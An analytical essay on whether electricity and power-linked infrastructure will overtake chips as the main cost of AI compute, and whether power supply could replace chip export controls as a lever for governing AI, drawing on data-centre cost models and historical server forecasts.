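# Electricity as a cost of AI compute and as a point of control

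## The argument and the facts it starts from

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes from AI chips, processors built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Since 2022 the United States has restricted which countries may buy the best of these chips, and the United States and the European Union have written rules that apply only above a certain amount of compute. Chips also need electricity. Some people argue that chips will become so cheap that electricity, and the equipment that delivers it, will become the main cost of large training runs. Governments could then influence AI through the power supply, even after their control over chips had weakened.

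### What a large AI data centre contains

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of networked computers. AI data centres differ from others mainly in using more power in a small space. Their basic unit is the rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall that takes up about half a square metre of floor. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, the general-purpose processors that manage them. It draws over 100 kilowatts, enough for a hundred American homes, while racks in other data centres commonly draw about 10 kilowatts.

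The GPUs sit this close together because training splits a single calculation across thousands of chips, which have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Short links inside the rack and a fast network between racks keep the chips from idling while they wait for each other's results.

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and at 100 kilowatts per rack, fans cannot carry that heat away. Operators therefore pump a liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant transfers its heat to water, which carries it out of the building to large refrigeration machines called chillers. Some chillers get rid of the heat by evaporating water in a cooling tower, and others by blowing outside air over their coils. Both kinds need outdoor equipment, which is visible in satellite images.

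Electricity usually reaches a data centre on a high-voltage line. A substation, whose main components are transformers, lowers the voltage, and further equipment lowers it in stages until the chips can use it. Some data centres also have on-site generation, meaning their own power plants. Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that serves OpenAI, starts on its own gas turbines and adds grid power later. Diesel generators provide backup power during outages, and the plans for one Anthropic data centre include 238 of them.

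### Watts, operations and dollars

A watt is one joule of energy per second. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. A megawatt of computing equipment means fewer than ten of the Nvidia racks, or some 700 GPUs at the most, and a gigawatt means up to about 700,000 GPUs. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the chips' share at less than half of an AI data centre's power, with much of the rest going to cooling. Engineers track the overhead through power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a facility's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. With a PUE of 1.25, a site that draws one gigawatt has 800 megawatts left for its racks. "A gigawatt data centre" can refer to either the site's total power or the power of its computing equipment, so two sites described this way may differ by hundreds of megawatts.

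Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site will need about one gigawatt, roughly Seattle's average consumption, and will cost $32 billion in construction and computing equipment. Its chips could together perform about 2×10^21 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. That is about two trillion operations for every joule that enters the site, and about 60 billion operations per second for every dollar spent.

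According to Ostrovsky, recent frontier models (the most capable ones) take around 10^26 FLOP to train. At its rated speed, the whole Abilene site would do this in 14 hours and use about 14 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Real runs take longer and use more electricity, because chips spend much of their time below their rated speed and developers seldom give an entire site to one run.

Two simple ratios set the cost of an operation:

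- chip cost per operation = price of the chip ÷ operations it performs over its working life
- electricity cost per operation = price of a joule × PUE ÷ energy efficiency

The chip cost falls when price-performance rises, meaning a dollar of chips buys more speed. The electricity cost falls when power gets cheaper or when chips become more energy efficient, meaning they perform more operations per joule. A new generation of chips usually improves both price-performance and energy efficiency, so how the balance between the two costs changes depends on which improves faster.

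Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI compute today, and Ostrovsky describes energy costs as small next to hardware costs. But the electricity bill does not include other costs that grow with power draw, such as generation, substations, cooling and the building. Together with the bill, these make up the power-linked cost. How strong the argument looks depends on whether a writer counts only the bill or the whole power-linked cost.

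### Why chips came first

Governments came to see compute as a way to govern AI because the other ingredients are hard to contain. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can decline to ship. A few companies also dominate chip design, fabrication, and the making of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. This concentration is one of four properties that make compute governable, according to the paper. A government with authority over those companies can deny chips to buyers abroad. The United States has done this chiefly to China, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes.

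Compute is also measurable, so lawmakers can base rules on it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and computing clusters above 10^20 FLOP per second. A cluster at the 10^20 threshold would draw about 50 megawatts if it performed as many operations per joule as Abilene.

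Control over chips may not last, which is why people look for other points of control. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, considers new chips fairly easy to track while so few factories make them. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to track, smuggled ones are harder still, and he thinks wide proliferation might be effectively irreversible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that countries could also build their own chip industries, which would end control through the supply chain, and export controls give them more reason to try. None of this has to happen soon. Barnett notes that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature.

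### The argument in four premises

Set out step by step, the case for power runs as follows.

1. The chip cost of an operation falls faster than its electricity cost.
2. Power therefore comes to dominate the cost of large training runs, or to limit them.
3. Large power supply is visible and slow to build.
4. Power is therefore a more durable control point than chips, a control point being an input through which an authority can see, condition or stop an activity.

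The parts of this argument come from different people, most of whom were not thinking about control. The best-known source for the first premise is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he expects the cost of intelligence to approach the cost of electricity as the construction of data centres becomes automated. He gave the US Senate the same forecast at a hearing in May 2025, saying that robots will make chips and network equipment ever more cheaply, "but an electron is an electron" (Lima-Strong, 2025, in *Transcript*). This leaves out energy efficiency. Each generation of chips performs more operations per joule, so cheap hardware is not enough for the premise to hold. Price-performance has to improve faster than energy efficiency for long enough to close the present gap between hardware and electricity costs.

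Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds some of the largest AI data centres, said at the Bosch Connected World conference in 2024 that chips had been scarce a year earlier, that transformers would run short next, and then "the next shortage will be electricity". According to New Atlas' *Elon Musk*, a fuller record of the talk, a great many transformers are needed because utilities deliver power at 100 to 300 kilovolts and it has to be reduced to about six volts. Musk expected the electricity shortage in 2025. At Davos in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, he said that the world would soon be producing "more chips than we can turn on", perhaps later that year, which was a year later than he had first predicted. He exempted China, whose growth in electricity he called tremendous, and a shortage that doesn't affect developers there is a weaker basis for control than one that affects every developer.

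In *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model, and an Assessment of Current-State AI*, Gao, Mittal and colleagues (2025) identify a "pentad" of AI components that a regulator might act on: humans and organisations, algorithms, data, compute and energy. They call energy supply "a key lever for policymakers" because governments can approve, restrict or modify energy projects, and they expect it to matter more as energy becomes a critical constraint. They also suggest energy use as a simple measure of how much computation an AI service performs. They reviewed the AI rules of the EU, China, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the United States as of mid-2024 and found none that regulated AI's energy use.

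The paper's framework is more developed than its evidence. Its evidence for the coming shortage is Musk's remark, similar statements by Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres' energy demand would rise 160% by 2030. It does not address whether control over power would outlast control over chips, and it gives no example of a government using an energy permit to steer an AI developer.

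Others propose similar controls without the economic argument. Some writers on AI safety see energy as another possible layer of defence alongside chip controls. In early 2026 Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed an Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would pause data center construction. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), an essay from the same side of politics, calls this a tempting shortcut that leaves the harder problem of democratic oversight of AI development unsolved.

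The third premise is well supported for sites that depend on the grid. Abilene had about 3,000 workers in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates its construction time at around two years. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate hearing that the company typically gets state and local permits in six to nine months but waits 18 to 24 months for a federal wetlands permit. However, xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines, and Epoch AI adds that xAI may have deployed some of them before it had permits. The premise also applies mainly to training. As Barnett notes, a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on only a few. A few GPUs use too little power for anyone to notice.

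The second premise uses the word "or" to join two claims that need to be separated. The cost claim is that electricity becomes a large share of what a run costs. The scarcity claim is that power becomes the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits how much compute developers can use. Altman made both claims in one answer to the Senate, saying that the cost of AI "will converge to the cost of energy" and that its abundance will be "limited by the abundance of energy". Luccioni (2025), in *AI Doesn’t Need More Energy — It Needs Less Concentration of Power*, quoted the two together as typical of Silicon Valley's vision of artificial general intelligence. Either claim can be true without the other. A company with a small electricity bill may wait years for a grid connection, while one that spends most of its money on electricity may be able to buy as much as it wants.

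If the cost claim is true, a government has some influence over the price of AI compute. A tax that doubles the price of electricity adds 10% to the cost of a run if electricity makes up 10% of that cost, and 60% if it makes up 60%. Such a tax could slow AI down in general, but it would not stop a particular developer that was willing to pay it, or affect one in another country. Chips attracted controls because few firms can make them, not because they were expensive. A cheap chip from a single factory would be easier to deny to someone than an expensive one sold by a thousand factories.

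Scarcity comes closer than high cost to giving control, because a refusal hurts a company more when it has nowhere else to go. But a scarce good goes to whoever pays most unless some authority decides who gets it, and high bids bring out new supply. Ostrovsky expects that operators who can pay for chips will probably manage to pay for power too, if necessary by quickly installing gas turbines. Control requires excludability, the practical ability to keep a particular user from getting an input, and neither a large electricity bill nor a queue for grid connections provides it.

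The fourth premise's comparison with chips is also harder to support than it looks. Chip controls weaken if production spreads to many countries, and electricity production did so long ago. The amount of power needed does limit the choice of countries somewhat. Epoch AI projects that AI data centres in the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and 30 gigawatts is about 5% of average generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but half of it in France and 90% in the UK. A single site needs much less. The largest that Epoch AI knew of, a Microsoft project of 3.3 gigawatts, would take about 5% of French generation or 9% of British. Delivering that much to one small area would be difficult, but a developer turned away by one government could ask many others.

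## What electricity costs in AI compute today

A data centre's owner pays for its chips once and for its electricity every month. To compare the two, analysts calculate the annual cost of ownership, which is the sum of a year's running costs, a year's share of the cost of the equipment and buildings, and the return that investors expect for the year. The electricity share is the year's electricity bill divided by this total.

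### Turning a purchase into a yearly cost

Suppose a company spends $100 on a server that will last five years. Dividing by five gives $20 a year, but that ignores the lenders and shareholders who put up the $100 and want a return until they get it back. The capital recovery factor covers both. It works like the fixed yearly payment on a mortgage:

- capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

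Here r is the cost of capital, meaning the yearly return investors require, and n is the lifetime in years. At a cost of capital of 8%, the factor for five years is 0.25, so the server costs about $25 a year. It costs $39 a year if it lasts three years and $19 if it lasts seven. A $100 building with a life of 20 years costs about $10 a year at the same 8%.

For chips, the lifetime affects the yearly cost more than the cost of capital does. Raising the return on capital from 8% to 12% adds about a tenth to the yearly cost of the five-year server, while cutting its life to three years adds more than half.

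### A one-gigawatt data centre

In May 2026 Epoch AI published Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier's model of what a typical AI data centre costs a US hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run the largest cloud services. Michael and Cottier assumed that the site has one gigawatt of computing equipment, all in 72-GPU Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks, and buys all its power from the grid.

They needed three further inputs for the electricity bill. The first is a PUE of 1.14, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated for data centres that specialise in AI. The second is a utilisation rate of 71%, which means that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average over the year. The third is a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of what industrial customers paid in each state in 2024, with more weight on the states that have more data-centre projects. A year has 8,760 hours,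 so:

- electricity used = 1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 terawatt-hours, or 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours
- electricity bill = 7.1 billion kWh × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion a year

Michael and Cottier put the annual cost of ownership at $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion for the whole site. That is just under $1 million an hour, of which about $67,500, or 7%, is electricity.

Most of the rest goes on servers. According to *Ben Cottier*, Epoch AI's page listing his work, the site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, and servers account for 60% of the annual cost. Subtracting the running cost from the annual total leaves $7.6 billion a year for capital. The model uses a recovery factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and a lower one, 0.13, for the facility because buildings last longer. These factors imply that the $38 billion consists of about $24 billion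 for computing and network equipment and about $14 billion for the building, its cooling, the substations and the outside cables. The table below is based on these figures.

| Item | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Network equipment | $0.7 billion | 8% |
| Building, cooling, substations, outside cables | $1.8 billion | 21% |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | 7% |
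| Maintenance, staff, taxes, water, land | $0.3 billion | 4% |

The second and third rows are approximate because Epoch AI rounds its recovery factors. The true figure for the building could be about $0.3 billion higher or lower.

### The power-linked cost

In Epoch AI's model, the building, cooling and substations cost about $1.8 billion a year, three times the electricity bill. Together with the bill, they make up the power-linked cost of $2.4 billion, or 28% of the annual cost. Including maintenance, water and other running costs would raise that share to about a third at most. Power stations have no separate row because the site buys electricity from the grid, at a price per kilowatt-hour that already covers generation and delivery.

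A site's electricity bill depends on its average power use, but its owner also has to pay for equipment that can handle the peak. Cooling takes more power on hot days when every chip is busy, and Epoch AI estimates a PUE of 1.4 at peak operation. At that PUE, a site with one gigawatt of computing equipment would draw 1.4 gigawatts, although its average over the year is about 0.8.

A site with its own power plant might pay more for power than one on the grid. The consultancy McKinsey allows $2.2 to $3.2 billion per gigawatt for generation and transmission in its forecast of data-centre investment, according to MUFG's *AI Capex Demands Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025). For 1.4 gigawatts that is $3.1 to $4.5 billion, which would add about a tenth to the $38 billion. At the facility's recovery factor, that is $0.4 to $0.6 billion a year before the owner buys any gas. Epoch AI also expects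 on-site generation to add to facility costs.

A government that taxes electricity or raises its price affects only the 7%. The owner pays the other 21% to builders and equipment makers before the site uses any electricity.

### Changing one input at a time

All of these inputs are uncertain, so the table shows how much the result changes with each one. The two totals for different lifetimes are Epoch AI's, and the other rows come from putting a new number into the formulas above.

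| Change | Electricity bill | Annual cost | Electricity share | Power-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | 7% | 28% |
| Electricity price doubles to 16.7 cents | $1.18 billion | $9.1 billion | 13% | 33% |
| PUE of 1.4 all year | $0.73 billion | $8.6 billion | 8% | 29% |
| Equipment at full power all year | $0.83 billion | $8.7 billion | 10% | 30% |
| Computing equipment lasts 3 years | $0.59 billion | $13 billion | 5% | 18% |
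| Computing equipment lasts 7 years | $0.59 billion | $7 billion | 8% | 34% |

Doubling the electricity price has the largest effect on electricity's share of the annual cost, and such an increase is realistic. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, although the wholesale price is only part of what a customer pays. Doubling the price raises the annual cost by only 7%. Electricity would make up half of the annual cost if it cost about $1.12 per kilowatt-hour, more than 13 times Epoch AI's figure.

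The lifetime of the chips has a much larger effect on the total. Extending it from three years to seven cuts the annual cost by about $6 billion, ten times the electricity bill. Nobody yet knows how long current AI chips will be worth running, and Epoch AI bases its lifetimes partly on what hyperscalers tell their investors. If the chips wear out or become obsolete early, electricity is a smaller share of the annual cost, because the owner must recover the price of the servers in fewer years.

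The choice of servers matters too. In Michael's earlier version of the model, a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's older DGX H100 servers cost $10.8 million per megawatt. Changing the scale, the servers and some of the prices lowered that cost by $2.3 million per megawatt, nearly four times the electricity cost in the new model.

Electricity's share gets much higher only if several unfavourable assumptions hold at once. With the doubled price, the peak PUE, full power all year and a seven-year equipment life, electricity comes to about a quarter of the annual cost. Some of these assumptions also make the compute cheaper. Chips that work at full power all year perform more operations, so the owner spreads the fixed costs over more of them.

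### Why other estimates differ

Published figures for electricity's share of the cost of AI range from 2% to 14%. They differ mostly because analysts count different things in the total cost, and partly because they calculate the electricity bill differently.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that energy made up 9%, on average, of the combined hardware and energy cost of a model's final training run. AI chips made up 44%, the rest of the server 29% and the network between servers 17%. The study covers 41 models from 2015 to 2023, each among the ten that had used the most training compute when it came out. It counts hardware cost as the value the hardware lost during the run, assuming that chips lose about 28% of their value a year because newer chips offer more for the money. It calculates electricity cost from the chips' rated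 power, the PUE and the number of chip-hours.

Cottier and his co-authors calculated that 9% from hardware and energy costs alone, leaving out the building. For four of the models, including GPT-4, they also counted experiments and the researchers' pay, and energy's share fell to between 2% and 6%. Energy would be a smaller share still of the hardware's purchase price. They estimated that the GPT-4 run cost $40 million, on hardware that had cost $800 million to buy. If energy made up the average 9% of the $40 million, it came to less than half a percent of the $800 million.

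Epoch AI's 2026 model gives almost the same answer if one leaves out the building and the other running costs. Electricity costs $0.59 billion, which is 9% of the $6.4 billion total for electricity, servers and networks. The comparison is loose, since the 2024 study did not count a return on the money invested and averaged over much older chips. Still, I see no sign in it that electricity had begun to overtake hardware as a cost by the time of the newer model.

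Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimate that a gigawatt site spends about $1.3 billion a year on electricity, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. That is more than twice Epoch AI's figure. Bernstein assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, while Epoch AI assumes 8.34 cents. At Bernstein's price, $1.3 billion buys about 8.7 terawatt-hours, which is what a site uses if it draws a full gigawatt all year.

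Foxconn, which assembles many of Nvidia's servers, uses the same yearly power bill of $1.3 billion for a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, Foxconn expects such a site to cost up to $47 billion, including 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, and estimates that the hardware's yearly depreciation is six times the power bill. Electricity is therefore 14% of depreciation and electricity combined. Applying Epoch AI's recovery factors to Foxconn's prices, to include the building and the cost of capital, lowers the share to about 12%. Using Epoch AI's electricity bill instead of Foxconn's would lower it further, to 6%.

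The figure that reached the most general readers came from Axios' *When (any) price is right*, which reported in February 2026, citing McKinsey, that power makes up as much as 7.6% of the capital expenditure of data centres. Axios used it to explain why large technology companies were offering to pay for their own power. The figure is close to Epoch AI's 7%, but it covers investment in power stations and transmission lines and excludes electricity bills. It comes from McKinsey's forecast of the investment that AI data centres would need from 2025 to 2030 under three levels of demand. In the highest of the three, according to the exhibit that MUFG reproduced, power takes $0.6 trillion of $7.9 trillion, or 7.6%. In the middle case it takes $0.3 trillion of $5.2 trillion, or about 6%. Axios was probably right that power is a small expense for these companies, but the figure it cited does not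 show that.

McKinsey's *The cost of compute* is more useful for estimating the power-linked cost. It forecasts that chips and other computing hardware will take 60% of the $5.2 trillion, land, materials and site development 15%, and power generation and transmission, cooling and electrical equipment 25%. The 40% that isn't hardware is close to the 37% in Epoch AI's model ($14 billion of $38 billion). Shares of up-front spending overstate the power-linked part, though, because a building stays in use after its first chips are replaced. In Epoch AI's model, the same $14 billion accounts for only 21% of the annual cost.

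Most of that money isn't spent on generating electricity. McKinsey's *The data center dividend* breaks down a larger sum, $6.7 trillion for all data centres, not only those for AI. About $0.4 trillion of it is for power generation and about $0.8 trillion is for electrical and mechanical equipment, including transformers and cooling. The argument that power-linked costs will come to dominate is therefore mostly about construction and heavy equipment.

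Comparing countries is another way to check these results. If electricity made up most of the cost of compute, compute would be cheapest where electricity is cheap. People often credit China with cheaper electricity and the United States with better chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America* quantified the comparison and concluded that the United States can build much more cost-efficient data centres.

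### The largest running cost

When people in the industry say that energy dominates the cost of AI, they are often talking about running costs, and electricity is the largest of these. In Epoch AI's model, electricity makes up about two thirds of a site's $0.9 billion in annual running costs, but running costs are 11% of the total annual cost. Bernstein's analysts also call power the largest operating cost and describe operating costs as modest next to capital costs.

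Applied Digital, which builds and leases data centres for AI and so has a reason to talk about running costs, states that electricity and lease payments make up more than 80% of operating expenses. This may be accurate for a tenant, because the landlord's spending on the building reaches the tenant as lease payments, which are operating expenses, while servers the tenant buys count as capital spending.

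Applied Digital calculates that a 100-megawatt site of average efficiency, paying 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, spends $125 million a year on electricity, and that a more efficient site paying 4 cents would spend $41 million. The $84 million saving is large next to a tenant's other running costs, but it is only about a tenth of the $850 million a year that 100 megawatts costs in Epoch AI's model. A 40-day delay in switching the site on would cancel the saving, because the owner has to pay for idle equipment too.

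Running costs determine when it makes sense to switch off old equipment. A company can't recover what it spent on servers by leaving them idle, so it is better off running them as long as they earn more than their electricity and upkeep cost. High electricity prices therefore make the oldest chips unprofitable first, because they do the least work per joule. A new site would remain worth running at much higher electricity prices. If customers of Epoch AI's hypothetical data centre paid just enough to cover its annual cost of $8.5 billion, switching it off would save the owner money only if electricity cost more than a dollar per kilowatt-hour.

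## Whether electricity will overtake chips as the main cost

Each operation costs a data centre's owner part of the chip's price and a little electricity. Both costs fall as chips improve. The chip cost is roughly ten times the electricity cost, so electricity will become the main cost only if the chip cost falls faster for long enough to close that gap.

### When electricity gains on chips

Call g the yearly growth in price-performance, e the yearly growth in energy efficiency, and p the yearly growth in the price of electricity after inflation. Each year the chip cost of an operation shrinks by a factor of 1 + g. The electricity cost shrinks by a factor of 1 + e and grows by a factor of 1 + p. The ratio of electricity cost to chip cost therefore changes each year by this factor:

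- (1 + g) × (1 + p) ÷ (1 + e)

If the price of power stays constant, the ratio rises only when g is larger than e. If both are 40% a year, compute becomes about 29 times cheaper in a decade, but electricity's share of the cost does not change.

Price-performance is speed per dollar and energy efficiency is speed per watt, so dividing the first by the second gives watts per dollar, a simpler way to state the same condition. Electricity's cost rises relative to that of chips when a dollar's worth of hardware draws more watts than a dollar's worth did the year before. *Assessing Trends Over Time in Performance, Costs, and Energy Use for Servers* (Koomey, Belady and colleagues, 2009) sets this out for ordinary servers. The ratio is a useful check on forecasts because it doesn't require measuring a chip's speed.

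### How fast chips have improved

The most direct measurement of price-performance comes from Epoch AI, which calculated it for each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025. For 24 kinds of AI chip, it multiplied peak speed by the number sold, added up the results and divided by total spending in constant 2025 dollars. It measured speed as operations per second times the number of bits in each operation, so a chip does not score higher just for using lower-precision arithmetic. On the fitted trend, performance per dollar rose 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

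Average performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while Nvidia's H100 dominated sales. It then grew at a rate of roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. Because the data include only one such switch, the estimated growth rate depends on how it is calculated, and comparing just the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. Over a longer period, Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which works out at 49% a year, in line with the fitted trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used for frontier training runs grows fivefold a year and their cost 3.5-fold, which gives a rough check of 43% a year.

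Older estimates are lower. Epoch AI earlier put the gain for leading chips at 30% a year. It priced each GPU with its share of an eight-GPU server, which is closer to what a data centre pays for than the bare chip. Before that, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gave a doubling time of 2.1 years, or 39% a year, for 33 chips that AI researchers commonly used.

The same 2023 study found that energy efficiency doubled every 3 years, or grew 26% a year. Its figures for both trends come from 32-bit arithmetic, and AI developers have mostly moved to shorter numbers and to special circuits that process them faster. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) used figures for 16-bit arithmetic on those circuits. The H100 reached 1.4×10^12 FLOP per joule, and a chip Meta designed for itself reached 2.1×10^12. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*,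 which lists work up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40% a year.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they came online between 2019 and early 2025. It measures efficiency as each system's peak speed divided by the power its whole data centre needed, including cooling and networks as well as chips. Efficiency rose 34% a year, with an interval of 25% to 43%. Nearly all of the gain came from new chips, because operators had already cut most of the overhead.

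### How long a crossover would take

In Epoch AI's cost model of a one-gigawatt site, electricity makes up 7% of the annual cost. Spending on electricity would have to grow about 13-fold relative to all other costs to make up half the total. The table shows how long that would take if the price of electricity kept pace with inflation.

| Growth in price-performance | Growth in energy efficiency | Change in the ratio each year | Electricity reaches half the cost after |
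|---|---|---|---|
| 49% (chips bought since 2023) | 40% (leading chips) | +6% | 42 years |
| 39% (2023 study) | 26% (2023 study) | +10% | 26 years |
| 49% | 34% (whole supercomputers) | +11% | 24 years |
| 66% (top of the interval) | 34% | +24% | 12 years |
| 36% (bottom of the interval) | 40% | −3% | never |
| 30% (earlier estimate) | 40% | −7% | never |

Whether electricity overtakes chips as the main cost depends on a small difference between two large growth rates, those of chips' price-performance and energy efficiency. The measurements are too rough to determine that difference. In the 2023 study, the interval for the doubling time of price-performance runs from 1.6 to 2.9 years. At 2.9 years, price-performance would improve at almost the same pace as energy efficiency, and the crossover would be centuries away.

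The calculation also makes a simplification that raises electricity's projected share, because it treats every other cost, including the building, as falling at the same rate per operation as the cost of chips. Owners size the cooling, substations and halls for a number of watts, so the cost of these facilities per operation falls only when chips do more work per joule or builders spend less per watt of capacity. In Epoch AI's model, the facilities cost three times as much as the electricity. If that proportion holds, electricity can never exceed a quarter of the total cost, however cheap chips become.

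The power-linked cost, which includes both the electricity bill and the building, starts at 28% of the total and needs to grow only about 2.6-fold relative to everything else to reach half. If it grows 49% a year and everything else grows 40%, that takes about 15 years. It takes about nine years at 49% and 34%, and about four at 66% and 34%. Several of these trends therefore support a forecast that the power-linked cost will become the main cost by 2040. None of them supports the same forecast for the electricity bill alone, unless buildings become much cheaper per watt.

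### Watts per dollar

The rates in the table measure different things. The 49% covers the average dollar spent on bare chips since 2023, the 40% covers the best chips available over a longer period, and the 34% covers whole data centres. Pairing them assumes that average and leading hardware improve at the same rate, which nobody has shown.

Pilz and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating cost and power for the same group of machines. The hardware cost of the leading supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year (interval 1.8 to 2.1), and their power needs grew 2.0-fold (interval 1.6 to 2.2). Going by the central estimates, watts per dollar rose 5% a year, and at that rate electricity would overtake chips as the main cost in about 50 years. But the intervals overlap so much that watts per dollar may not have risen at all, and individual systems show no rise.

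| System | Hardware cost | Power, including cooling | Watts per $1,000 of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, a US government supercomputer (2019) | $0.2 billion | 13 MW | 65 |
| Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis (March 2025) | $7 billion | 300 MW | 43 |
| Epoch AI's model site with GB200 racks (2026) | $24 billion | 1.14 GW | 48 |
| Foxconn's site with Vera Rubin racks (2026) | $32 billion | 1 GW | 31 |

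The last column is power divided by cost, and its figures are rough. Pilz and colleagues expect their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the truth in 90% of cases, and public buyers such as Summit's often get larger discounts than companies. Foxconn's row counts only the racks, at its price of $9.1 million each. If its gigawatt refers to the computing equipment alone, the figure is about 35 watts per $1,000. Even so, hardware would have to draw somewhat over 600 watts per $1,000 for electricity to make up half the cost, and the figures in the column are neither close to that nor rising towards it. Pilz and colleagues also extended their trends to 2030, which gave a leading supercomputer with $200 billion of hardware and a 9-gigawatt power supply. That is 45 watts per $1,000, about the same as Colossus.

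Of the four figures, Foxconn's covers the newest hardware, Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. Vera Rubin costs more per watt, so at the same electricity price, and with the chips equally busy, electricity will be a smaller share of the cost at Vera Rubin sites than at sites with GB200 racks.

### The forecast of 2005

Twenty years ago, engineers predicted that electricity would overtake hardware as the main cost of ordinary servers, and their case was stronger than the case for AI chips is today. Luiz André Barroso, who led Google's platforms engineering group, compared three successive generations of Google's servers in *The Price of Performance* (2005). Performance per dollar had risen with each generation, but performance per watt had stayed roughly flat, so e was close to zero and power rose about as fast as speed.

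Barroso warned that if performance per watt stayed flat, power costs could easily overtake hardware costs, possibly by a large margin. In his most extreme projection, with performance and power both growing 50% a year, he imagined power companies giving servers away to customers who signed long contracts. When he wrote, a typical server cost about $3,000 and drew 200 watts on average, and cooling and losses in power delivery easily doubled that to 400. Over four years, at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity came to about $1,260, or 42% of the server's price. In Epoch AI's model of an AI site, the yearly electricity bill is about 10% of the yearly cost of the servers and network.

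Christian Belady made a more precise forecast in 2007, in the trade magazine Electronics Cooling. He wrote that servers had become 75 times faster for the same price and 16 times faster per watt over eight years. Those gains equal 72% a year for price-performance and 41% for energy efficiency, so watts per dollar had grown nearly fivefold over the period. The energy efficiency of AI chips is improving at almost the same rate today, but server price-performance was growing much faster than Epoch AI's 49%.

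Belady also counted the cost of the building. Over three years, a $4,000 server drawing 500 watts used $2,628 of electricity, and its share of the power and cooling equipment came to another $3,300. He expected electricity alone to cost more than the server by 2008, and energy and infrastructure together to reach 75% of the total by 2014. Two of his assumptions pushed the result up. He used a PUE of 2, meaning cooling and losses used as much power as the servers, and he assumed an expensive type of building with a duplicate of every power system.

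Many people in the industry concluded that power was already the largest cost. James Hamilton, who designed data centres at Microsoft, had heard this so often that he built a spreadsheet to check it. In *Cost of Power in Large-Scale Data Centers*, he spread the price of servers over three years and the price of power and cooling equipment over 15, charged 5% a year for the money, and compared the monthly payments with the electricity bill. For a 15-megawatt site with about 50,000 servers, Hamilton (2008), in *Where Does the Power Go and What to do About it?*, arrived at these monthly figures:

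| Item | Cost per month | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $3.0 million | 53% |
| Power and cooling equipment | $1.3 million | 23% |
| Electricity | $1.0 million | 19% |
| Other infrastructure | $0.3 million | 5% |

Electricity was the third-largest cost. Hamilton concluded that the industry was wrong to call the electricity bill the dominant cost, but nearly right about power as a whole, since power-related items made up 42% of the total. He wrote that this fully burdened cost of power "does, or soon will, dominate all other data center costs".

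In 2009, Koomey, Belady and colleagues found that performance per dollar spent on servers had recently grown faster than performance per watt in every example they examined. They calculated that if both double in two years, the total cost of a computation halves. If performance per watt doesn't improve at all, the total cost falls by only 32%, because each dollar of new servers needs twice the power and cooling. They saw signs that growth in power use had begun to slow since 2006, when the industry started paying attention to it, but they wanted more research before relying on them. A later article in ACM Queue again warned that the energy to run a computer would soon cost more than the computer.

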